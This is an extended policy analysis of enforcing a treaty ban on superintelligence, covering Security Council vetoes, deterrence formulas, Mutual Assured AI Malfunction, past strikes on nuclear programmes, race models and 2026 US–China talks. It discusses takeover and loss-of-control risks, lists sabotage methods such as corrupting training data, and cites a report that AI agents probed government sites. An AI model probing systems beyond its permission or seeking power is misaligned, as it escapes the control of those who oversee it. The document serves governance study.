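| Sanctions | The Council can call for them, but governments can also act alone | Veto the Council's call, but not other governments' own sanctions |
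| Refusal to supply chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly the supplying countries | Use the chips and factories it already has |
| Sabotage, seizure or air strikes | Any party, with a review by the Council afterwards | Defend itself or retaliate |

The United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, but any party may launch a strike without the others' consent. A government that was refused an inspection would have to choose between doing nothing and using force without proof. This is a serious flaw, because an inspection is the step most likely to clear up a false alarm.

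*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the problem. Its 15-member council approves inspections by majority vote, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. Eight members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the government's objections, which would presumably make both countries less willing to sign.

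A violator could also leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The earlier MIRI text requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. That state would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

Refusing to supply chips works slowly, because a violator's existing chips remain usable for several years. Switching them off would be much faster. The later draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, but under the consensus rule an accused member could veto this too. The parties could instead agree in advance that chips stop working unless inspectors regularly reauthorize them. A violator could then not keep its chips running by blocking a vote, and would have to bypass the device.

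The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may be years away. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as aggression. But a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise, and countries outside the treaty would not have made it.

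### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member: the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member involved in a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it can veto sanctions or force against itself.

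The Council therefore can't punish the two countries most able to build superintelligence. In February 2022, eleven members voted for a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. Permanent members also use the veto to protect other countries. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, although the other thirteen members voted for them.

Governments can act without the Security Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted exports of chips to Russia. These measures hurt Russia, but it continued the war. This shows that a veto does not protect a great power from sanctions, but that a determined great power can endure them.

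The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if a participating country complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could block the relief by veto, so none could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

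A treaty on AI could apply the same device to the permanent members. They could agree that sanctions on any violator would begin automatically unless the Council voted to stop them, so the violator could not veto them. Each member would have to give up the protection of its veto before knowing which of them would later need it. Governments would still have to enforce the sanctions, and the Russian and Chinese reaction in 2025 suggests that some would refuse.

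### When a threat is large enough to deter

A government that considers breaking the rule can weigh what it would gain by succeeding against what it would lose if others stopped it. Let *p* be the chance that others stop it, *C* the cost of being stopped and *G* the gain from success. The threat deters a rational violator only if:

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

This is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*).

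Suppose a government values success at $1 trillion and would lose $100 billion in wasted investment and sanctions if others stopped it. To deter it, the chance of being stopped must exceed 91%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the two amounts.

| Gain from success | Cost of being stopped | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 91% |
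| $10 trillion | $100 billion | 99% |

Whether penalties work depends largely on how much a government's leaders value success, which can differ enormously from one government to another. Ordinary sanctions will hardly affect the decisions of leaders who expect superintelligence to give them permanent control of the world.

The calculation changes if leaders also think the system might kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. If success is worth $1 trillion, the expected gain disappears once leaders count extinction as a loss of more than $19 trillion, roughly a year of China's economic output. Such leaders would need no threat to deter them. If they valued success at $100 trillion, though, the loss would have to exceed $1,900 trillion.

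Enforcers can influence both a violator's chance of being stopped and its loss if stopped, but they gain more by stopping violations than by punishing them. A better chance of stopping the project makes the loss more likely and the gain less likely. At an 80% chance of being stopped, the loss must be at least a quarter of the gain to deter a violation. At 95%, about a twentieth is enough.

The formula leaves out what a government risks by obeying. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may break the rule to avoid being dominated, even if it expects to be caught. Inspections therefore also prevent breaches by showing each side that the other is not cheating.

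### Whether there is enough time

Others can still stop a government that isn't deterred if they find the work, decide what to do and act before the breakout time runs out.

Suppose a secret site has 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation, and its owner needs a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 290 days. Under MIRI's draft, the accused government has five days to explain itself and one more day to admit inspectors. If the inspection takes two weeks, governments argue for 30 days, and sabotage or a strike takes another 30 days to prepare, the response takes 80 days. To stop the run before it finishes, enforcers must therefore find the site within the first 210 days. At the 30% yearly chance of detection used earlier, they would have about a 19% chance of doing so.

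If the run needs more or less computing, the result changes completely.

| Computing the violator needs | Length of the run | Time left to find the site after allowing 80 days to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | None |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 210 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 7.7 years |

If a violator needs 10²⁵ FLOP, the response comes too late even if an informant reports the site on the first day. If it needs 10²⁷, governments could debate for a year and still respond in time. The amount of computing needed matters far more than the treaty's deadlines, because it can vary a hundredfold, while diplomats might save a few weeks at best. Each tenfold drop in the computing needed moves a violator up one row in the table.

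Political delay can still waste the time available to respond. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile in question.

A state might also break the rule openly, and Scher and colleagues note that methods for detecting secret violations cannot prevent this. If a government expelled the inspectors from data centres holding a million H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, well before an 80-day response ended. The parties therefore need obstacles to be in place before an open breach, such as slow chip-to-chip connections that would take months to replace.

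### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might sabotage a dangerous project whether or not a treaty required it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this idea. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

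They argue that any state's attempt to build superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because the state could dominate every other country if it kept control of the superintelligence and might destroy them all if it lost control. Rivals will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds. Large AI projects are easy to disable because they depend on huge data centres, complicated software and many employees. Each state should expect others to ruin any attempt it makes, and so decide not to try.

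*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the means in order of severity:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the result is disappointing and the cause is unclear.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

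Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They deny calling for attacks and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, much as Cold War theorists described nuclear deterrence.

They do not expect the arrangement to stay stable by itself. Each side must know how the other would respond, so that it doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. States should improve their cyberattacks so that they can avoid using missiles, and put large data centres far from cities in case someone uses missiles anyway. States should also keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, because threats may not deter them. They also need a way to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reduces these requirements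 to being able to see enough of the other side's work and being able to sabotage it. It adds that governments could improve both abilities.

MAIM would not need a Security Council vote or a court, and one great power can threaten another with it. That makes it the most direct reply to the claim that nobody could enforce a ban. But states would have to know when to attack, be able to do enough damage, and be willing to accept the consequences.

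### Can rivals see the line?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because governments can usually detect a missile attack and tell who launched it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI has no comparable trigger. A country can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems to justify an attack. Its rivals may also be unable to tell how capable its models are. Some of these points build on earlier work by the defence analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr.

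Two other critiques focus on visibility. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

One of MAIM's originators replied to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments on their article. He proposed a definite red line: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thought this research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Governments could refine the line over time through official and unofficial talks.

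MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Automated research might proceed faster than expected, and the models doing it might have been doing ordinary programming the day before. A foreign spy would have to judge what a developer's next model will be able to do, which even the developer cannot reliably predict.

MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs to know that its rival has crossed the line before it can credibly threaten to respond, and without inspections it may not know. It could threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist.

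These criticisms are persuasive against a line based on what AI systems can do, but weaker against one based on chips. MIRI proposes an earlier, more visible trigger, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A treaty that limited training and required owners to declare their chips would provide such a line. It would also help with another of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that most people currently regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. If a government broke a promise not to hold undeclared chips, its rivals could more easily justify a response.

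### Would sabotage stop the project or only delay it?

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, where the violator expects the project to fail, from deterrence by punishment, where the violator expects to suffer even if the project succeeds. Denial is usually more stable because the deterrer doesn't have to threaten anything outside the project. But MIRI doubts that sabotage could achieve denial, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong.

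MIRI compares attacks on AI chips with Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's centrifuges but probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at a secret site, a 290-day training run would take 326 days. The delay would be useful if a strike were already being prepared, but it would not persuade anyone to abandon the project.

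The critique also reports that in war games about AI, teams playing the United States and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but its writer had not yet seen a game in which they stopped development altogether. He acknowledges that he had seen few games, and a game's results also depend on what its designers assume about sabotage.

A violator could try to protect its chips by spreading them over many sites or burying them. Suppose it used ten equal sites, and an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each. The attacker would have only a 35% chance of destroying all ten, but on average it would destroy 90% of the chips. A run on the remaining tenth would take ten times as long. Dispersal therefore protects a project well only if the attacker can't find most of the sites, or if a small fraction of the chips is enough.

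*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that burying a large data centre would take years longer and cost far more than building one above ground. Rivals could sabotage the construction, and being underground would not protect the site from hackers or disloyal employees. This is a good argument for a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a state could hide a thousand chips in an existing tunnel much more cheaply.

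An attacker can stop a project rather than just delay it by striking again whenever it recovers. That takes years of good intelligence and political will, and it assumes that the project still needs big data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects such a regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a project needs. It also warns that the states involved would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side while policing rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

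### Would anyone carry out the threat?

An attack on a rival's data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could also undermine MAIM by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear rules.

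MAIM also works only if the important decision-makers already believe in the threat, as *Against racing to AGI* observes. If American leaders thought China was bluffing, they would continue, and China would have to attack or back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a superpower would not remain passive while its rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Another defender commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article that states have a reason to attack only if they expect a large gap in capabilities. By this reasoning, stealing the leader's model weights would also enforce MAIM, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. It would be a poor way to enforce a ban, though, since a second country would then have the dangerous model.

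The same defender suggested that states which value stability should agree to keep their projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating their chips, disclosing the chips' locations and leaving the data centres unprotected. MAIM would then look much like a treaty with inspections. It would add little to a ban except a means of enforcement, without which the ban would depend on goodwill.

### What sanctions, sabotage and strikes have achieved

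Governments have used most of these methods against nuclear programmes, with mixed results.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate directly. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it expanded its secret work on enriching uranium, which was much harder to detect. Historians disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb or made Saddam Hussein pursue one more seriously.

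The Israeli strike on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 was more successful. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs from inside the building in March, so Israel took about six months to decide and act. US President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the reactor, preferring diplomacy. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria's leader, Bashar al-Assad, to pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria cleared the site, and there is no evidence that it ever built another reactor. Its nuclear program had depended on North Korean help and a single building, so one strike destroyed most of the program.

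Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. For months, Iranian engineers did not know why the centrifuges were failing. But they replaced the broken machines, and Iran's production of enriched uranium continued to grow. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The attack killed nobody and didn't start a war, which is why MAIM's proponents would like states to have more weapons of this kind.

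In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later, American bombers dropped twelve of the world's largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plant inside the mountain at Fordow, and also bombed Natanz. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

The effect of the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme is disputed. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon publicly estimated one to two years. The head of the IAEA said that the damage was severe but not total, and that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Outsiders knew less about the programme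 after the strikes, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July and inspectors could no longer confirm where that uranium was.

Governments responded to North Korea's nuclear programme mainly with negotiation and sanctions. In 1994, the American government considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor, but North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul. Washington instead negotiated an agreement that froze plutonium production for about eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and made them far stricter in 2016 and 2017. North Korea carried out six tests and kept its weapons. The sanctions cut off most of its legal exports, but its leaders valued the bomb more, and China did not want sanctions severe enough to bring down the government. Negotiation delayed North Korea's programme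 for longer than the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's, by any known estimate.

A single strike on a secret AI programme could do more lasting damage than one on these nuclear programmes, but the enforcer might have less time to act. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it could replace the ones it lost. Most countries can't make advanced AI chips, so if a treaty controlled the supply, a state that lost 10,000 chips might never replace them. China is the main exception, because it has its own chip industry. The strike must come before the violator has finished training the model and copied the weights elsewhere. Israel could wait six months because Syria's reactor was not yet producing anything, but an enforcer might not have that long if the training had already begun.

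### When the violator has nuclear weapons

None of the countries hit by these strikes had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, Soviet diplomats sounded out the American government about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. By then China had a small arsenal, and Moscow did not attack either. A government with a strong motive to stop a rival may still decide that an attack is too dangerous.

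But nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025. These attacks were limited and came during conflicts that had already begun. A raid on an American or Chinese data centre would be harder to keep limited if the owner believed the project would decide who ruled the world.

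Whether a threat to strike is credible depends on how the enforcer weighs the danger of the AI project against the danger of war. Suppose its leaders think that a secret project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a strike would halve this, and that the strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war. If they consider the two disasters equally bad, the strike is worthwhile, because it removes ten percentage points of risk and adds five. If they think the project has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the strike removes one point and adds five, so it is not worthwhile. The violator will try to estimate what the enforcer believes. A country whose leaders talk about AI mainly as an economic opportunity will find it hard to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war to stop a training run.

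Against a nuclear power, governments would probably rely on non-lethal measures, such as exposing the programme, secretly sabotaging it, or cutting off the country's trade and chip supply. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory for its chips. China used this kind of leverage in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets. The United States later suspended some of its own export restrictions as part of a trade truce. Economic pressure can therefore change a great power's policy, at least when its leaders do not consider that policy essential to national survival.

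The other parties could also resume their own AI development. This is the most credible threat, because they could carry it out without anyone's permission and without attacking anyone. It would make the violator less likely to end up as the only developer, which may deter a government that wants a lead more than it wants the technology. But carrying out the threat would restart the race. The American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 had the same weakness, since it freed the United States to build missiles but did not remove Russia's.

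Most of these measures take months or years to work. If a nuclear power could finish building superhuman AI in three months, they would come too late, and the other governments would have only sabotage or force left. Sanctions and a chip embargo would have time to work if the country needed several years because the treaty had removed most of the world's training chips.

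## Whether the United States and China would join and comply

Governments would need threats less if the United States and China wanted to follow the rule anyway. Whether they would depends on what each expects to gain from superintelligence and what it believes about the other.

### Two countries with two choices

Suppose the United States and China can each keep a ban or break it by building superintelligence. If both keep it, each scores 0. If only one builds superintelligence, that country gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the expected gains and losses cancel out, but racing lowers each country's score by 20. Each cell shows the American score first, then the Chinese one.

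| | China keeps the ban | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the ban | 0, 0 | −100, 100 |
| US builds | 100, −100 | −20, −20 |

If China obeys the ban, the United States does better by building (100 instead of 0). If China builds, the United States still does better by building (−20 instead of −100). China faces the same choice, so both build and end up with −20, when both would have got 0 by obeying the ban. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone don't solve it, because a government that is certain its rival is obeying still wants to build. Somebody has to stop that government from building or punish it for doing so, with the sanctions or sabotage already described.

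*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between states by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that definition, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. In the model, domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI is a later one. Leaders who feared both dangers equally would not face the same dilemma.

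### How fear of superintelligence changes the choice

The table leaves out the possibility that superintelligence destroys everyone, including its builder. Let *q* be the chance of this if anybody builds it, and count the disaster as −1,000 for each country. A country that builds alone then expects:

100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q* = 100 − 1,100*q*

If *q* is above 1/11 (about 9%), this is worse than the 0 it would get if both kept the ban. The next table gives one country's expected score in each case.

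| Chance of disaster | Both keep the ban | It builds alone | Both build | It keeps the ban and the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | −20 | −100 |
| 5% | 0 | 45 | −69 | −145 |
| 10% | 0 | −10 | −118 | −190 |
| 20% | 0 | −120 | −216 | −280 |

At 5%, each country still wants to build regardless of what the other does. At 10%, neither wants to build if the other obeys, but each would build if the other did. This second case is an assurance game, in which each government will obey the ban if it is confident enough that the other will, so inspections that provide this confidence may be enough.

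The 9% threshold depends on the scores. Leaders who think the disaster would be only as bad as being left behind would build unless they put the chance of disaster above 50%. A 1% chance would be enough to deter leaders who think it would be a hundred times as bad.

Many experts' estimates are close to the threshold in this example. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that Dario Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization". But presidents will make the decision, and they may not share these estimates.

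### When one side doubts the other

Two governments that both fear superintelligence may still build it if each is unsure that the other fears it too. Suppose American leaders put the chance of disaster at 10%, but think there is a chance *s* that Chinese leaders don't believe in the danger and will build. For the United States, the expected value of keeping the ban is −190*s*, and the expected value of building is −10 × (1 − *s*) − 118*s*. Keeping the ban is better only if *s* is below about 12%. If American leaders instead put the chance of disaster at 20%, they could keep the ban even with *s* as high as 65%.

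One country's doubts about the other can also lead both to build superhuman AI. Chinese leaders might believe it is dangerous but suspect that American leaders do not. They would then build it to protect themselves, and American leaders who expected this would build it too.

Inspections help because the United States only has to worry about a Chinese project that nobody stops. If inspectors and enforcers would stop four out of five secret projects, the United States could accept up to a 61% chance that China would try one, even at a 10% chance of disaster. At a 5% chance of disaster, the same inspections would deter a violator only if getting caught also carried a penalty.

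### What models of AI races add

In more detailed models, too, the same danger can lead to either a race or restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and going slowly are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even when it is very fast, a race is still possible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder in a model of this kind.

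*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates when safe and unsafe development are stable in a simple game between two players, each of whom always develops AI safely or always develops it unsafely. If unsafe development has less than a 51.5% chance of ending in disaster, only unsafe development is stable. Above 92.1%, only safe development is stable. Between those thresholds, either can be stable. Both thresholds are much higher than 9%, mainly because a player whose unsafe development ends in disaster loses only its winnings.

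The best-known model of an AI race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes in detail. Each team has a capability level, which determines how quickly it could build the technology without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

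Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is equally happy if its rival wins safely. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's level of safety is:

safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader took more precautions, its rival could overtake it by taking fewer, and would prefer to do so. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. A larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer.

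Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This finding may not count against inspections under a treaty, because the teams in their model can't agree to slow down and learn only how closely a rival is following. Treaty inspectors would also tell each government whether its rival was complying.

### What an American pause would buy

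The United States could slow down without waiting for China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. That is close to Epoch AI's January 2026 finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Officials and experts described the gap between American and Chinese AI differently in late 2026. Trump said in November that America was leading "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.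 China can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if its companies learn from American models and published research.

The gap measures how long a follower needs to reach a point the leader has already passed, not how quickly the follower could go further with nobody ahead to copy. China might catch up after six months and then need years to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. An American pause of six months would therefore give up most of the lead, but would not necessarily let China build superintelligence first.

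A country has a stronger reason to pause alone if competition itself makes a disaster more likely. Suppose one builder creates a 10% risk and two racing builders create a 20% risk. By the scores used earlier, joining the race gives −216 and staying out gives −190, so a government should stay out even if its rival continues. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that racing would raise the risk because countries would have less time for safety research, keep more secrets and loosen restraints on their systems. But it warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

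### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has agreed to limit its development. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

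The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China until the spring of 2026. Officials then became alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that could break into computer systems, and in May Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, and that China's commerce ministry described a first dialogue on AI. After Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and promised another exchange in November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents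 would be serious enough to report.

On 10 November, Bessent said the governments were setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The governments did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

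On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The announcement was a change of tone. In September, Trump had told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said after Shenzhen that he would accept moderate regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban could well do that, since investors have funded companies to build much more powerful AI. American leaders still talk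 as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent, for example, said of the race, "We must stay ahead."

Chinese leaders use more cooperative language. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But promising to keep AI under human control does not commit China to stop making it more powerful. A country that is behind in AI also benefits from talks that slow the leader.

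Export controls complicate the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted China's access to rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Beijing might accept strict limits on its own chips if American chips faced the same limits, but it has little reason to trust such an offer while Washington openly tries to stay ahead.

McGuire thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He may be right for now, but American policy had already changed within weeks of the alarm over Mythos, and a worse incident could change both governments' views again.

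### The White House accord and the companies' pauses

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might discover dangerous work inside a company, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a training run and does not restrain Chinese competitors.

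OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

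Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would again. This weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But the companies paused because of problems with their own models, for weeks rather than years, and chose when to restart themselves. A company might decide differently if a rival were overtaking it.

### Starting with smaller agreements

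Few advocates expect Washington and Beijing to accept a ban in one step. MIRI proposes the following order:

1. Both governments promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and research at home, share limited information and pay for work on verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The governments regularly disclose what their most powerful systems can do and what hardware they use, and warn each other before major training runs.
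3. They negotiate limits on training and test inspection methods together.
4. They turn these limits into a treaty and persuade other countries to join.

The dialogue announced in September covers part of the second step, but the governments have skipped much of the first. Even the American chip-tracking bill does not cover chips inside the United States.

Amodei suggested a different sequence to the Security Council. He would start with an agreement every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways for governments to check each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system.

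Small agreements give each side a reason to comply, because cheating would forfeit later benefits. If each exchange of information is worth 2 to a government, and cheating once would gain it 5 but end the exchanges, it does better to cooperate when it expects at least three more exchanges. This reasoning fails if the government expects to gain permanent dominance by building superintelligence, because it would no longer care about the exchanges. Compliance with small agreements is therefore only weak evidence that a country would comply with the final ban.

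Even a warning channel would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on what to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that neither government has one body with both the authority and the expertise to run such a dialogue.

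Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of risks. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, and want the channel set up before a crisis. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also favours frequent meetings between technical experts, but warns against turning them into a negotiation in which each side gives something up. Avoiding such a negotiation may help the talks continue, but a ban would eventually require one.

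### Building verification before governments want a ban

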